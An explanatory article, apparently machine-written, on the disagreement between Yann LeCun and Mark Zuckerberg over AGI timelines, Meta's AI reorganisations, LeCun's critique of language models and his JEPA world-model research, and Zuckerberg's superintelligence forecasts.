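# Conflicting AGI timelines inside Meta: Yann LeCun, Mark Zuckerberg and the 2025 reorganisation

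## Who decided Meta's AI direction, and what did they disagree about?

In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, announced that the company's long-term aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The same week Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told an audience in Davos that "we're nowhere near human level intelligence", according to Axios' *Meta's "general intelligence" quest* (2024). On 30 June 2025, while LeCun was still chief AI scientist, Zuckerberg told staff that superintelligence, AI that surpasses people, was "coming into sight", according to a memo obtained by Fortune (2025).

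Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and makes most of its money from advertising. It has run an AI research lab since 2013 and has released its own large language models, called Llama, since 2023. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text. Its developers then train it further to answer, reason and act. LeCun held that such models would never reach human-level intelligence, but Zuckerberg built the company's AI effort around them. Neither had changed his view when LeCun left in late 2025 to start his own company.

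### Who could decide what

Zuckerberg had the final say over Meta's AI direction. He is chairman and chief executive, and his shares carry a majority of the votes, so no colleague or investor could overrule him. He recruited LeCun, set AGI as the goal, and chose who would run the language models. He turned his own attention to AI rather late. In April 2023, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that he, Zuckerberg and the product chief, Chris Cox, were spending "most" of their time on a new AI team (Fortune, 2023).

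Smith's *The rise of Yann LeCun* (2025) traces LeCun's scientific standing to the late 1980s, when he developed convolutional neural networks, a design for recognising images that banks later used to read cheques. He shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He ran Meta's research laboratory for about its first four years and then shaped its scientific direction, but he had no product team and no control over Llama.

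Cox, the chief product officer, had the line authority that LeCun lacked. The group that built Llama reported to him from 2023, the research laboratory did so from 2024, and he decided how both were organised.

Alexandr Wang had no say in Meta's AI direction until June 2025, when Meta invested $14.3 billion in his start-up, Scale AI, and Zuckerberg made him, at 28, Meta's first chief AI officer, in charge of all its AI teams. Wang had cofounded Scale in 2016, and its many contractors label training data for AI companies, including Meta (Goldman, 2025, *Meta's 'superintelligence' effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble*). Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) interprets Zuckerberg's choice of a start-up founder over a veteran researcher as a bet on an outsider's urgency.

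### The laboratory and the product group

Facebook, as Meta then called itself, announced the laboratory in December 2013. Zuckerberg had told investors about an AI working group that October, and he went to NeurIPS, the field's main conference, to recruit researchers, according to Meta's *Celebrating 10 years of FAIR* (2023). LeCun became the first director and kept a part-time professorship at New York University. AFP's *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab* (2013) quoted him describing the job as "the ambitious, long-term goal of bringing about major advances in artificial intelligence". Quartz later wrote that Zuckerberg had come to him with a blank cheque.

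The laboratory was named Facebook AI Research, or FAIR; the company later changed the F to "Fundamental". Its researchers published their work and released much of their code. In a 2018 post marking the lab's fifth anniversary, Facebook said the lab's ultimate goal was to understand intelligence and discover its principles. It also described research that trained machines to predict the next frames in video clips, in the hope that they would learn how the world works, somewhat as babies do by watching. LeCun's alternative to language models grew out of this research, which was under way well before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

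In January 2018 LeCun gave up running FAIR and became chief AI scientist. Facebook had hired Jérôme Pesenti for a new post overseeing both FAIR and the Applied Machine Learning group, which put AI into its products. Quartz reported that LeCun kept control of the research direction while Pesenti took over daily operations. LeCun now reported to Pesenti, who reported to the chief technology officer. LeCun said he was "quite happy" to hand over the management of more than a hundred researchers.

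Accounts differ on whether LeCun also gave up speaking for the company on AI. Quartz listed the role of AI evangelist among the duties he was giving up. Analytics India Magazine's *Why Did Facebook Shake Up Its AI Research Team?* says his new post covered scientific direction, AI strategy and external evangelism, and adds that FAIR's management had changed some months earlier. LeCun spoke in public often over the next seven years, which suggests the magazine was right.

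Pesenti left in June 2022, when Meta broke up its central AI organisation and moved most of the work to product teams, an arrangement Meta (2022) called a "decentralized organizational structure". FAIR joined the research unit of Reality Labs, the division that makes headsets and smart glasses, according to Axios' *Meta reorganization aims to decentralize Facebook's AI efforts* (2022). Joelle Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University, led FAIR from 2023 until she announced her departure in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Newspapers still described FAIR as LeCun's lab, and he did shape its ideas, but he did not manage it.

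On 27 February 2023, three days after releasing the first Llama, Meta separated product work on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, from longer-term research by creating a product group called GenAI. Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products* (2023) reported that Ahmad Al-Dahle, who had spent sixteen years at Apple, would lead the group under Cox, and that researchers on longer-term work would stay outside it. The group started with dozens of employees from across the company, according to Fortune (2023). Zuckerberg's public aims for it were modest, with creative tools first and "AI personas" later, and he did not mention general intelligence.

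FAIR built the first Llama. The GenAI organisation built Llama 2, and from then on Cox's side of the company was responsible for Meta's language models. LeCun has said he had almost nothing to do with them after the original Llama, The Decoder reported when he left. So for more than two years before his departure, while his doubts about language models made headlines, other people were building Meta's.

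### Who reported to whom before June 2025

When Zuckerberg announced the AGI goal in January 2024, he also moved FAIR from Bosworth's organisation to Cox's. Kahn (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent*, described this as a merger of FAIR and GenAI, but they remained separate teams under Cox. In a note to employees obtained by the Verge reporter Alex Heath, Cox wrote of "moving FAIR and GenAI closer together", with Llama as "the primary launch vehicle for progress towards AGI".

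They were still separate on 27 May 2025, when Cox made his last reorganisation before Wang arrived. Axios, which saw the memo, reported in *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) that Connor Hayes would run a team for AI products, such as the Meta AI assistant. Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel would run a unit called AGI Foundations, which was responsible for Llama. FAIR stayed separate from both but lost one multimedia team to AGI Foundations. Smith writes that LeCun reported to Cox, and to Wang after June.

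LeCun's opinions did not bind the company. He could argue that Llama was the wrong approach to human-level AI, and part of his job was to talk about the science in public, but Al-Dahle and Cox decided what Llama would be, and Zuckerberg set its purpose. LeCun clarified his own role in July 2025, after Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT, chief scientist of the new superintelligence division. In Briefly's *Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun clarifies his role*, he describes his post as "Chief Scientist for FAIR", always concerned with long-term research and "the next AI paradigms". A biographical note to a later conversation between LeCun and Manyika uses the same title. He was therefore chief scientist of one laboratory, although the title the public knew suggested a broader role.

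For years, Meta's AI leaders shared LeCun's lack of enthusiasm for AGI. Kahn recalls that Pesenti, while in charge of AI, dismissed the term as "technobabble", and that the product teams wanted special-purpose systems for jobs like tagging photos or catching fake accounts. As late as 30 November 2023, Pineau wrote on Meta's site that she expected many diverse AIs "rather than a single AGI", and that world models would help overcome the limits of current systems. Seven weeks later, Zuckerberg broke with that view and made general intelligence the goal.

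### What the words mean

Some of the apparent contradiction comes from vocabulary. An AI *timeline* is a person's or company's estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. The estimate is only as clear as the definition of that level, which kept changing at Meta.

Kahn defines AGI as a single system that can perform most of the cognitive tasks a person can. Zuckerberg told The Verge in January 2024 that he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition", and he left open whether he meant human level, somewhat above it, or "some far-future super intelligence". He cared about breadth, meaning a system with many different capabilities, including reasoning and intuition. He also acknowledged that one use of the word was recruiting, because the best researchers want to work on the more ambitious problems.

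LeCun avoids the term "AGI". He speaks of "advanced machine intelligence" or *human-level AI*, by which he means the full range of human abilities, including an understanding of the physical world. When he confirmed in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, he wrote that his new company would build systems that understand the physical world, have lasting memory, reason, and plan long chains of actions (quoted in Fortune, 2025). At Davos, he said no robot could match a cat working out how to jump onto a piece of furniture, or a ten-year-old who learns on the first try to clear the table and load the dishwasher. He blamed a lack of intelligence, since the robots themselves can be built.

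*Superintelligence* is an even looser term. Goldman says it usually means AI that could surpass the collective intelligence of humanity. In his June 2025 memo, Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence for everyone", which sounds more like a very capable assistant for each user. A company could plausibly expect that soon while still thinking that AI surpassing humanity was far off.

A *world model* is a system that predicts how its surroundings will change, including as a result of its own actions, and can use those predictions to plan. A robot with a good world model could predict that a glass will fall if pushed off a table, and choose not to push it. LeCun thought this was what AI was missing, for reasons covered in a separate section.

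### Three questions in one quarrel

The dispute covers several questions that press accounts tend to treat as a single disagreement about how close AGI is. Goldman's article, for instance, goes in two sentences from FAIR never having claimed to pursue superintelligence, to LeCun's dislike of the term AGI, to his doubts about language models. Whether language models can reach human-level AI is a separate question from when any method will. How much to spend in the meantime is a business decision that depends on both and on much else. Someone can think language models will never reach human-level AI and still expect it soon, if a better method is nearly ready.

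| Question | LeCun | Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| Can language models get there? | No; it needs systems with world models | Treated Llama as the main route, without saying that language models alone would do |
| When will any method get there? | Possible, but a long way off; about a decade for world models to mature | No date in January 2024; "coming into sight" in June 2025 |
| How much to spend meanwhile? | Gave priority to long-term research | Very large sums on chips, data centres and hiring |

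LeCun and Zuckerberg disagreed most about method, though their positions were not direct opposites. In Smith's summary, LeCun held that language models will never achieve human-level reasoning and planning. When Zuckerberg set the AGI goal, he said it would need advances in every area of AI, "from reasoning to planning to coding to memory", a list that overlaps heavily with LeCun's own. He never offered a technical argument that making language models bigger would supply all of these advances, but he still chose language models as the technology Meta would build.

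The disagreement over dates is hard to measure. Kahn reports that LeCun thought AGI might be possible eventually but that researchers were a long way from achieving it. In Davos, LeCun said he would be happy to see something as smart as a cat by the end of his career. His estimate of about a decade is for world models to mature, which is an earlier milestone than human-level AI. Zuckerberg's phrase "coming into sight" includes no date. The gap between LeCun's decade and Zuckerberg's timeline could be eight years or almost nothing, depending on what Zuckerberg meant by superintelligence.

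Zuckerberg's view had its clearest consequences in spending. In January 2024 he said Meta would have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then its most advanced, and total computing power equal to 600,000 of them. The Verge cited analysts who estimated that Meta received 150,000 H100s in 2023, as many as Microsoft and three times as many as any other customer. Unlike Microsoft and Google, Meta had no cloud business that also needed the chips. There is little evidence of LeCun's view on the spending. He wanted research on world models to go ahead, and Zuckerberg seems to have shown a good deal of interest in the idea, according to Windows Central. LeCun's doubts about language models did not commit him to opposing the chips, because researchers can train world models on the same hardware, and Meta needed plenty of it to run assistants for its users whether or not those assistants ever became intelligent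 in his sense.

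## Why did Yann LeCun think language models would not reach human-level intelligence?

In June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, LeCun posted a 62-page position paper called "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence". Most of what he later said against language models grew out of it. JEPA Wiki's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes the paper as a blueprint. In ZDNET's *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, he similarly compared it to giving the basic principles of rockets without the details of how to build one.

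LeCun's 2022 paper "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" starts from the question of how machines could learn as efficiently as people and animals do. One of his examples was that a teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours, while self-driving cars had vastly more practice and still fell short. LeCun argued that the teenager already has a good model of how objects move, learned in childhood mostly by watching, and only has to learn how the car behaves.

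LeCun proposed a machine with several cooperating modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the surroundings. A world model predicts the state that would follow each possible action, a cost module scores how undesirable that state would be, and an actor searches for the actions with the lowest score. The machine also has a short-term memory and a module that sets up the others for each task. A language model is a single network without these parts, and it predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. He wrote that making such networks bigger would not be enough, because they need data made up of symbols from a fixed set and can reason only in very limited ways.

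The paper is about method and sets no date for human-level AI. The arguments LeCun built on it over the next four years were also about method and set no date, though listeners often took them as predictions that it was far off.

### Errors that add up

LeCun's best-known argument, made in March 2023 in a debate on whether language models need contact with the physical world to understand anything, concerns how these models write. The network reads all the text so far, gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Engineers call this *auto-regressive* generation. *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* stresses that there is no hidden plan with slots for ideas, and that only the text passes from one step to the next.

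If each token has the same independent probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n. When e is 0.01, a 100-token answer has about a 37 per cent chance of being right, and a 1,000-token answer about 0.004 per cent.

| Chance of error per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
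| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

In LeCun's argument, cutting the error rate e tenfold only allows an answer ten times as long. In his thread on the argument, which *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, he granted that training can make e smaller but said it cannot remove the problem. In the slides for his Harvard talk of 28 March 2024 (LeCun, 2024), he wrote that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" and that the fault is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". According to PPC Land, he was still making the same argument at New York University in September 2025.

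LeCun's argument had some merit. When people played chess against early versions of ChatGPT, the model would at some point write that a queen had been captured when it was still on the board. It then continued as if the capture had happened, and its moves made less and less sense.

But the formula holds only if errors are independent and permanent, and neither is generally true. LeCun called independence a strong assumption when he put the argument to the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recalls in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* Fridman asked whether training on mostly true text might pull a model back towards the truth. Many tokens are also almost determined by the words before them. When Sawtell-Rickson gave a small Llama model the words "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of", it added "Facebook". A long answer may contain only a few dozen places where the model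 could plausibly go wrong, so its length in tokens is a poor guide to its chance of being right.

The assumption that errors are permanent matters more. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether real systems behave that way, especially when something checks their output. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake at each token, but then a 10 per cent chance per token of catching and retracting it. In the long run, the model is on track about 91 per cent of the time. With the same 1 per cent error rate, LeCun's formula gives it almost no chance of still being on track after a thousand tokens.

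Checking has an equally large effect. With e still at 1 per cent, a model that has to complete a 1,000-token task in one go succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts, which means generating about 23 million tokens. If a checker inspects the work every 100 tokens and sends the model back to the last sound point, each stretch takes 2.7 attempts on average, and the whole task takes about 2,700 tokens.

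LeCun has conceded much of this, in his own terms. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation in *Dædalus* with James Manyika, a senior Google executive, he describes systems in which a language model produces many candidate answers and a second network rates them and keeps the best. He calls these systems "no longer pure LLMs" and their method a very primitive form of search. He also says that when the outputs are programs or mathematical proofs, one can run and check them.

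The argument works against a model that can neither go back nor check its work, which fairly described most chatbots in March 2023. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, often abandoning one approach to try another. The other leading developers soon released similar models. LeCun kept using the "doomed" slide for at least a year after o1's release, although the products had by then moved away from what it described.

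### What a child sees

In his March 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, LeCun also made an argument about data, comparing what a language model reads with what a small child sees. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* goes through the claims in that interview one by one.

LeCun compared the data used to train a language model with the data a young child takes in through sight. A large model of the time trained on about 10^13 tokens. At two bytes each, that is 2 × 10^13 bytes, which would take a person reading eight hours a day some 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds, and LeCun put the capacity of the optic nerve at roughly 20 megabytes per second. At that rate, the child has taken in about 1.15 × 10^15 bytes through sight, more than fifty times as much data as the model. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026)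 reports that he made the same comparison at a conference in Paris in July 2026.

The obvious objection, which *Highlights* also raises, is that the signal carries orders of magnitude less information than its raw byte count suggests. Neighbouring points in a scene are nearly always alike, and so are successive moments. A baby staring at the ceiling receives the same 20 megabytes per second as one watching a dog. If only one byte in a hundred carries new information, the child's total falls below the model's.

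LeCun replies that redundancy helps, because a system that learns by predicting one part of its input from another needs the parts to be related and could learn nothing from pure noise. That is a good point about how such systems learn, but it undercuts the arithmetic, because the number of bytes then no longer measures how much there is to learn. His own design, described below, discards most of the bytes. People blind from birth are another problem for his argument, since they reach full human intelligence without any data from the optic nerve. But they can still touch, hear and move about, so their case counts against the importance of vision in particular and leaves open whether text alone would be enough.

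These objections don't refute a more modest version of the argument, which is that people don't write down what everybody knows, so text may leave out the basics of the physical world. LeCun made a testable prediction from this in January 2022, also with Fridman. He described putting an object on a table and pushing the table, which obviously moves the object too. He believed that no text anywhere explained this, and said that a machine trained on text would never learn it, even a "GPT-5000".

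He was proved wrong within about a year, when OpenAI's language models began answering the question correctly, along with many variations on it. Even if the interview itself had put the answer into the training data, that would hardly explain the variations. Text turned out to imply a great deal of physics, because stories, instructions and accident reports make sense only if objects behave as they do. A model that correctly predicts that the cup will move may still be unable to predict how far it will slide, which a robot needs to know. LeCun's case now rests more on that kind of knowledge.

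### What he thought was missing

By the time he left Meta, LeCun usually said that language models lacked an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, and the ability to reason and plan. He gives his reasons for most of these claims in *Learning Abstractions*.

LeCun argued that the physical world is harder to predict than text. A language model cannot predict exactly which word comes next, but it can give a probability to every word in its vocabulary because the vocabulary is finite. Nobody can do the same for the next frame of a video, because the number of possible frames is astronomically large and most of their detail depends on things the camera has not seen. Many researchers tried cutting images into small squares and treating each like a word, but LeCun said this "doesn't work that well".

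Scientists deal with the same difficulty by ignoring most of the detail. The ideal gas law relates the pressure of a gas to its volume and temperature and leaves out the position and speed of every molecule. LeCun says scientists could in principle describe a conversation between two people with quantum field theory, but they use psychology instead. He thinks intelligence depends on finding a description that keeps only what can be predicted.

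Planning requires a world model, which lets a machine search for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, even in situations it has never encountered. LeCun says a pure language model does no such search and has to be trained in advance for every kind of situation. Developers pay experts to write example answers, but the possible questions are endless, and on a rare one, he says, "the system that appeared amazingly smart suddenly looks totally stupid".

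LeCun wanted machines to have a memory that they update as things happen to them. A language model stores what it learned in training in its connection strengths, which normally stay fixed afterwards, and keeps the current conversation only as input text. Developers have since given chatbots a version of the memory LeCun wanted by saving notes and feeding them back as text, which is useful but clumsier than what he had in mind.

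The reply to LeCun's argument about planning is that a language model can search in words. It can write down three approaches, follow each a little way, and drop the ones that fail, and models trained to reason do this routinely. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun answers that search should happen in an abstract space rather than in language, as it does in people. He may well be right that this is more efficient, but his conclusion that language models will never reach human-level intelligence requires the stronger claim that searching in language cannot work.

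In February 2025, while he was at Meta, LeCun told the news agency AFP that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs", and Fortune (2025) reported that a majority of academics in the field seemed to agree. This claim was only about scaling, and many people who expected human-level AI within a few years also expected it to need more than bigger models.

### How JEPA differs from predicting the next word

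LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Like next-word prediction, it is meant to make a network learn about the world by guessing something hidden from it, but the network has to guess something different.

To train a language model, engineers give it the start of a passage and have it assign a probability to every possible next token. They then adjust the network so that the token that actually came next becomes slightly more likely, and repeat this trillions of times, always with the literal text as the target.

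Training a JEPA on video goes as follows:

1. The engineers cut a clip into small blocks, each two frames deep and 16 pixels square, and hide many of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers that serve as a summary of what is there.
3. A second copy of the encoder, whose settings are a slow-moving average of the first one's, summarises the complete clip.
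4. Another network, the predictor, takes the summary of the visible part and guesses the summary of the hidden part.
5. The training adjusts the encoder and predictor to shrink the gap between the guessed summary and the real one.

A JEPA does not try to redraw the missing pixels. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a field of grass. A system that has to produce pixels must place every blade, whereas a JEPA can learn to follow the moving object in front of the field and ignore the grass.

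Because the summary is not fixed in advance, the encoder could learn to produce the same numbers for every input, and its predictions would then be perfect but useless. LeCun calls this collapse. The slow-moving copy is meant to prevent this. Training never adjusts that copy directly, so the two networks cannot simply converge on the same uninformative output.

### The robot test

The best evidence that this works comes from V-JEPA 2, which LeCun and colleagues at FAIR released in June 2025. They trained an encoder with about a billion adjustable parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a smaller predictor on under 62 hours of robot arm video and a record of the arm's movements. The predictor learned to predict, in summary form, what the scene would look like after a given movement. The robot footage had no labels for the task or for whether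 the attempt succeeded.

The researchers then connected the system to two robot arms of the same make, each with a single cheap camera, in laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They gave it a picture of the desired result. At each step, the system predicted the outcomes of many possible sequences of movements and chose the sequence whose outcome was closest to the picture. It carried out only the first movement, then repeated the process with a new camera image. This is the loop described in the 2022 paper, with a world model at its centre.

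V-JEPA 2 moved the hand to within 4 centimetres of the target in all three reaching tests. Grasping and moving objects was harder, and the team ran ten trials of each task. Meta put the success rate at 65 to 80 per cent for picking up unfamiliar objects and setting them down elsewhere. For these tasks the researchers also had to supply two intermediate pictures, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination. They compared V-JEPA 2 with Octo, a system that learns by imitating more than a million recorded robot movements, and with a version of Nvidia's Cosmos, which generates video. All three did well at reaching, but their results differed when the arm had to handle objects.

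That is a success for the idea, since the robot planned in places it had never seen with very little robot data. But the robot is still far from being able to clear a dinner table. Its arm moved at most about 13 centimetres per step, and people had already divided the longer tasks into parts for it.

Two details in the paper complicate LeCun's wider argument. First, the robot predictor is itself auto-regressive, meaning it feeds each prediction back in to make the next one. The team added a term to the training to reduce the build-up of errors, so the weakness he attributed to language models affects any system that predicts step by step, including his. Second, the model was trained on a million hours of video, some sixty times the waking life of a four-year-old, yet it falls far short of a four-year-old and lacks the child's common sense. The footage was low in resolution and the network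 could not touch anything, which may explain part of the gap. Going from 2 million to 22 million videos improved the encoder's average score on six recognition tests by one percentage point.

The team also connected the encoder to a language model and got leading scores for models of its size on questions about videos. So the two approaches can be combined, which LeCun's talk of dead ends tends to obscure.

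*World Models* (June 2026), a survey, still cited V-JEPA 2 as the robot result for JEPA. AMI Labs, which LeCun founded when he left Meta, raised over $1 billion in early 2026 to develop JEPA. In March it was still at the research stage, and a saleable product was expected to take around five years.

### His own forecasts

LeCun told *Learning Abstractions* there was "no question in my mind" that machines would one day match people in every domain. He has also given timelines for this, which are shorter than his reputation suggests.

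In late 2023 LeCun still spoke of human-level AI as decades away. By October 2024 he was telling an audience that getting his own programme to work would take years, "if not a decade", and that Zuckerberg kept asking him how long it would be. The same month he noted that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had just predicted superintelligence within "a few thousand days", or roughly six to nine years. LeCun said the two of them did not really disagree, but added that these things usually take longer than expected. Their estimates were a few years apart, although the public saw LeCun as a sceptic and Altman as an enthusiast. They disagreed about whether language models would reach human-level intelligence.

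| Date | What LeCun forecast | How it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Human-level AI in several years, perhaps a decade | Open until about 2034 |
| January 2025 | Within three to five years, nobody sensible will use language models as the core of an AI system | Open until January 2030, with little sign of it |
| March 2025 | World models that reason and plan, at small scale, in three to five years | Open until 2030; V-JEPA 2 was an early step |
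| Turn of 2026 | "Baby" versions of his new systems within a year, full-scale ones a few years later | The first part falls due within weeks |

LeCun made his most definite forecast at Davos in January 2025. He said the present approach would last three to five years, and that after five "nobody in their right mind would use them anymore", at least as the central component. Nearly two years later, language models are at the centre of every leading AI system, and one of them produced the most celebrated AI achievement of 2026. The forecast could still come true, but only if this changed quickly. If language models instead became one part of a larger system, it would be hard to judge whether he had been right.

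The last row comes from LeCun's departing interview with the Financial Times, in which he conceded that "maybe there is an obstacle we're not seeing yet", as The Decoder reported. He hedges forecasts about his own method in this way, but rarely those about language models. In a talk at Brown University, reported in April 2026, he said the industry had invested hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that language models would reach human-level intelligence, and called that assumption "complete BS".

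### The Riemann proof and the car

The hardest test of his view so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the zeros of a certain function all lie on a line, apart from some well-understood exceptions, and mathematicians had failed to prove it since. A proof would pin down how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge wrote that he had guided the model through the argument and that it then "began to leave me in awe", according to Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*.

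Two days later Elon Musk declared on X that superintelligence had arrived and welcomed everyone to the singularity, while Meta's Alexandr Wang wrote that superintelligence was on its way. LeCun replied to Musk, though the French site Numerama contrasted his reply with Wang's post (Imperatrice, 2026, *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*). He wrote sarcastically that he had learned that day that we have superintelligence but still no Level 5 self-driving cars. He said AI could not do what a 17-year-old learns in twenty hours, and robots came nowhere near what an eight-year-old does without training. He implied that they fell short of cats too. The Telugu-language newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026) has the fullest account of the exchange.

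The proof seriously weakens the argument from accumulating error. The formula rules out long proofs, since one false step ruins them, yet a language model helped to produce one that the best mathematicians had failed to find for more than a century. The proof also weakens LeCun's description of these models, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype*, as largely advanced systems for retrieving information, although he excepted "narrow domains" and could put mathematics among them. In May 2026 he had offered another standard, paraphrasing the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know". The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that he meant solving new problems without prior training. By any ordinary reading, the proof meets that standard, because although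 Claude had trained on a great deal of mathematics, nobody could have trained it on this answer.

Much of the rest of LeCun's argument is unaffected. His objections to predicting tokens have least force in mathematics, which uses a finite set of symbols and has exact standards of correctness. The proof is little evidence about whether such a model can run a household robot. LeCun can also point out that people have long overrated mathematical skill as a mark of intelligence. In *Learning Abstractions* he recalls that science fiction once tested a robot's intelligence by asking it for an integral, which software now does easily, and that a $30 gadget beats most people at chess. Alpöge's role also fits LeCun's expectation, in the same work, that scientists will direct AI systems for a long time, much as an adviser directs a doctoral student.

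LeCun could make the weaker reply that a system able to reason at length and test its own steps is no longer a pure language model. That would make his claim that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence easy to defend but nearly empty, because every leading developer moved beyond pure language models some time ago.

His remark about driving is accurate as worded. A Level 5 car could drive itself anywhere a person could, and nobody sells one. Andhrajyothy notes that Tesla's new Cybercab is at Level 4, which covers only certain areas and conditions, and that Musk, who once promised Level 5 by 2021, now says it is unnecessary. But Level 4 cars can drive themselves within those limits. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, and by its own analysis has far fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers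 over the same distance.

The software in those cars doesn't prove either side right. Waymo combines cameras, radar and laser sensors with networks trained for driving. One component, which helps with unusual scenes, derives from Google's Gemini, a language model that also handles images. Another predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path for the car, which is close to what LeCun means by a world model, though it is not a JEPA. He is plainly right about learning speed, since the teenager in his example needs twenty hours, while Waymo's system has driven many millions of miles on public roads and billions more in simulation.

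## When did Zuckerberg say superintelligence would arrive?

In his main public statements from January 2024 to July 2026, Mark Zuckerberg never named a year when he expected superintelligence to arrive. He came closest on 30 July 2025, when he told investors that it would shape all of Meta's systems "on the trajectory of a few years". Otherwise he set goals, passed on what other people expected, or used phrases with no clear time frame, such as "in sight".

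| Date | Audience | Timing | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | The public | None given | Goal |
| April 2025 | Podcast listeners | "Five or 10 years"? "I don't know, maybe" | Open question |
| 30 June 2025 | Meta staff | "Coming into sight" | Forecast without a date |
| 30 July 2025 | The public | "Now in sight"; the rest of the decade "decisive" | Forecast without a date |
| 30 July 2025 | Investors | "A few years" | Loose forecast |
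| 29 October 2025 | Investors | A few years, or five, seven or more | Report of others' forecasts |
| 28 January 2026 | Investors | "Major AI acceleration" during 2026 | Forecast about pace |
| 29 April 2026 | Investors | "On track" | Goal, with a claim of progress |
| 29 July 2026 | Investors | "Closer" | Claim of progress |

### A goal, then forecasts about programming

Zuckerberg's January 2024 announcement, aimed at the public and potential recruits, set a goal without defining it or giving a date, so he could not be proved wrong.

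A year later he made his first forecasts with a deadline, which were about programming. In January 2025 he said on Joe Rogan's podcast that "probably in 2025" Meta and its competitors would have an AI that could "effectively be a sort of midlevel engineer". Entrepreneur's *Meta Is Building AI That Can Write Code Like a Mid-Level Engineer* has the full quotation. Later that month he again raised the idea of automating programming inside Meta in a post about the company's plans (Fortune, 2025).

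Zuckerberg gave investors a more careful version on Meta's quarterly earnings call on 29 January, where investment analysts question its executives. Steiner (2025) printed the transcript in *Zuckerberg says he's focused on growing Facebook's 'cultural influence'*. Zuckerberg expected 2025 to be the year when it "becomes possible to build" an AI agent with the abilities of a good mid-level engineer. When an analyst asked about new products, he added that nobody would see one "extremely widely deployed" that year, and that the more dramatic change would come in 2026 and beyond. He had told Rogan that companies would have such an agent in 2025, but he told investors only that it would become possible to build one that year.

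In the April 2025 podcast interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, Dwarkesh Patel presented Zuckerberg with an argument that many people in AI laboratories find persuasive. The argument is that once AI can do all the work of software engineers and AI researchers, a company can run millions of copies of it. Those copies could repeat the progress from the first Llama to the fourth in weeks or months, and then do it again, until they reach superintelligence. This process, in which AI systems do the research that improves the next AI systems and people contribute less and less, is usually called *recursive self-improvement*.

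Zuckerberg called the argument "pretty compelling" and said it was why Meta had a big coding effort. But he disagreed with people who expect it to happen very fast. A company building a data centre that uses a gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, has to get permits, find the energy and construct the building. Nvidia needs time to make each new generation of chips work reliably. People also need time to learn how to use AI assistants, and the assistants need time to learn about them.

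Zuckerberg gave a more unusual reason from Meta's advertising business. The ads team improves its system by trying changes on groups of users and measuring the results. Each test needs hundreds of thousands or millions of people before the team can trust the result, so even with 3.5 billion users Meta can run only a limited number. A few years earlier, Meta had started a project in which software studied every past experiment and proposed new ones. But the team already had more good ideas than it could test, so software that supplied more ideas of ordinary quality added nothing.

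Zuckerberg concluded that the AI's average idea would have to beat everything the team was already testing to be even marginally useful. That is too strict, since an AI's idea only has to beat the weakest human idea that currently gets tested. His general point still holds, and it also applies to AI research, where laboratories are often short of computing power for experiments. An AI that writes code a hundred times faster doesn't speed up research a hundredfold if the experiments still take as long.

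Zuckerberg thought AI would clear this bar "pretty quickly". He then asked whether, in "five or 10 years", no group of people would be able to produce a hypothesis as good as the AI's, and said, "I don't know, maybe." He was talking about ideas for experiments, which is narrower than superintelligence. LeCun had said the previous October that his own route to human-level AI would take years and perhaps a decade, so the two men's timelines were hard to tell apart by date in the spring of 2025.

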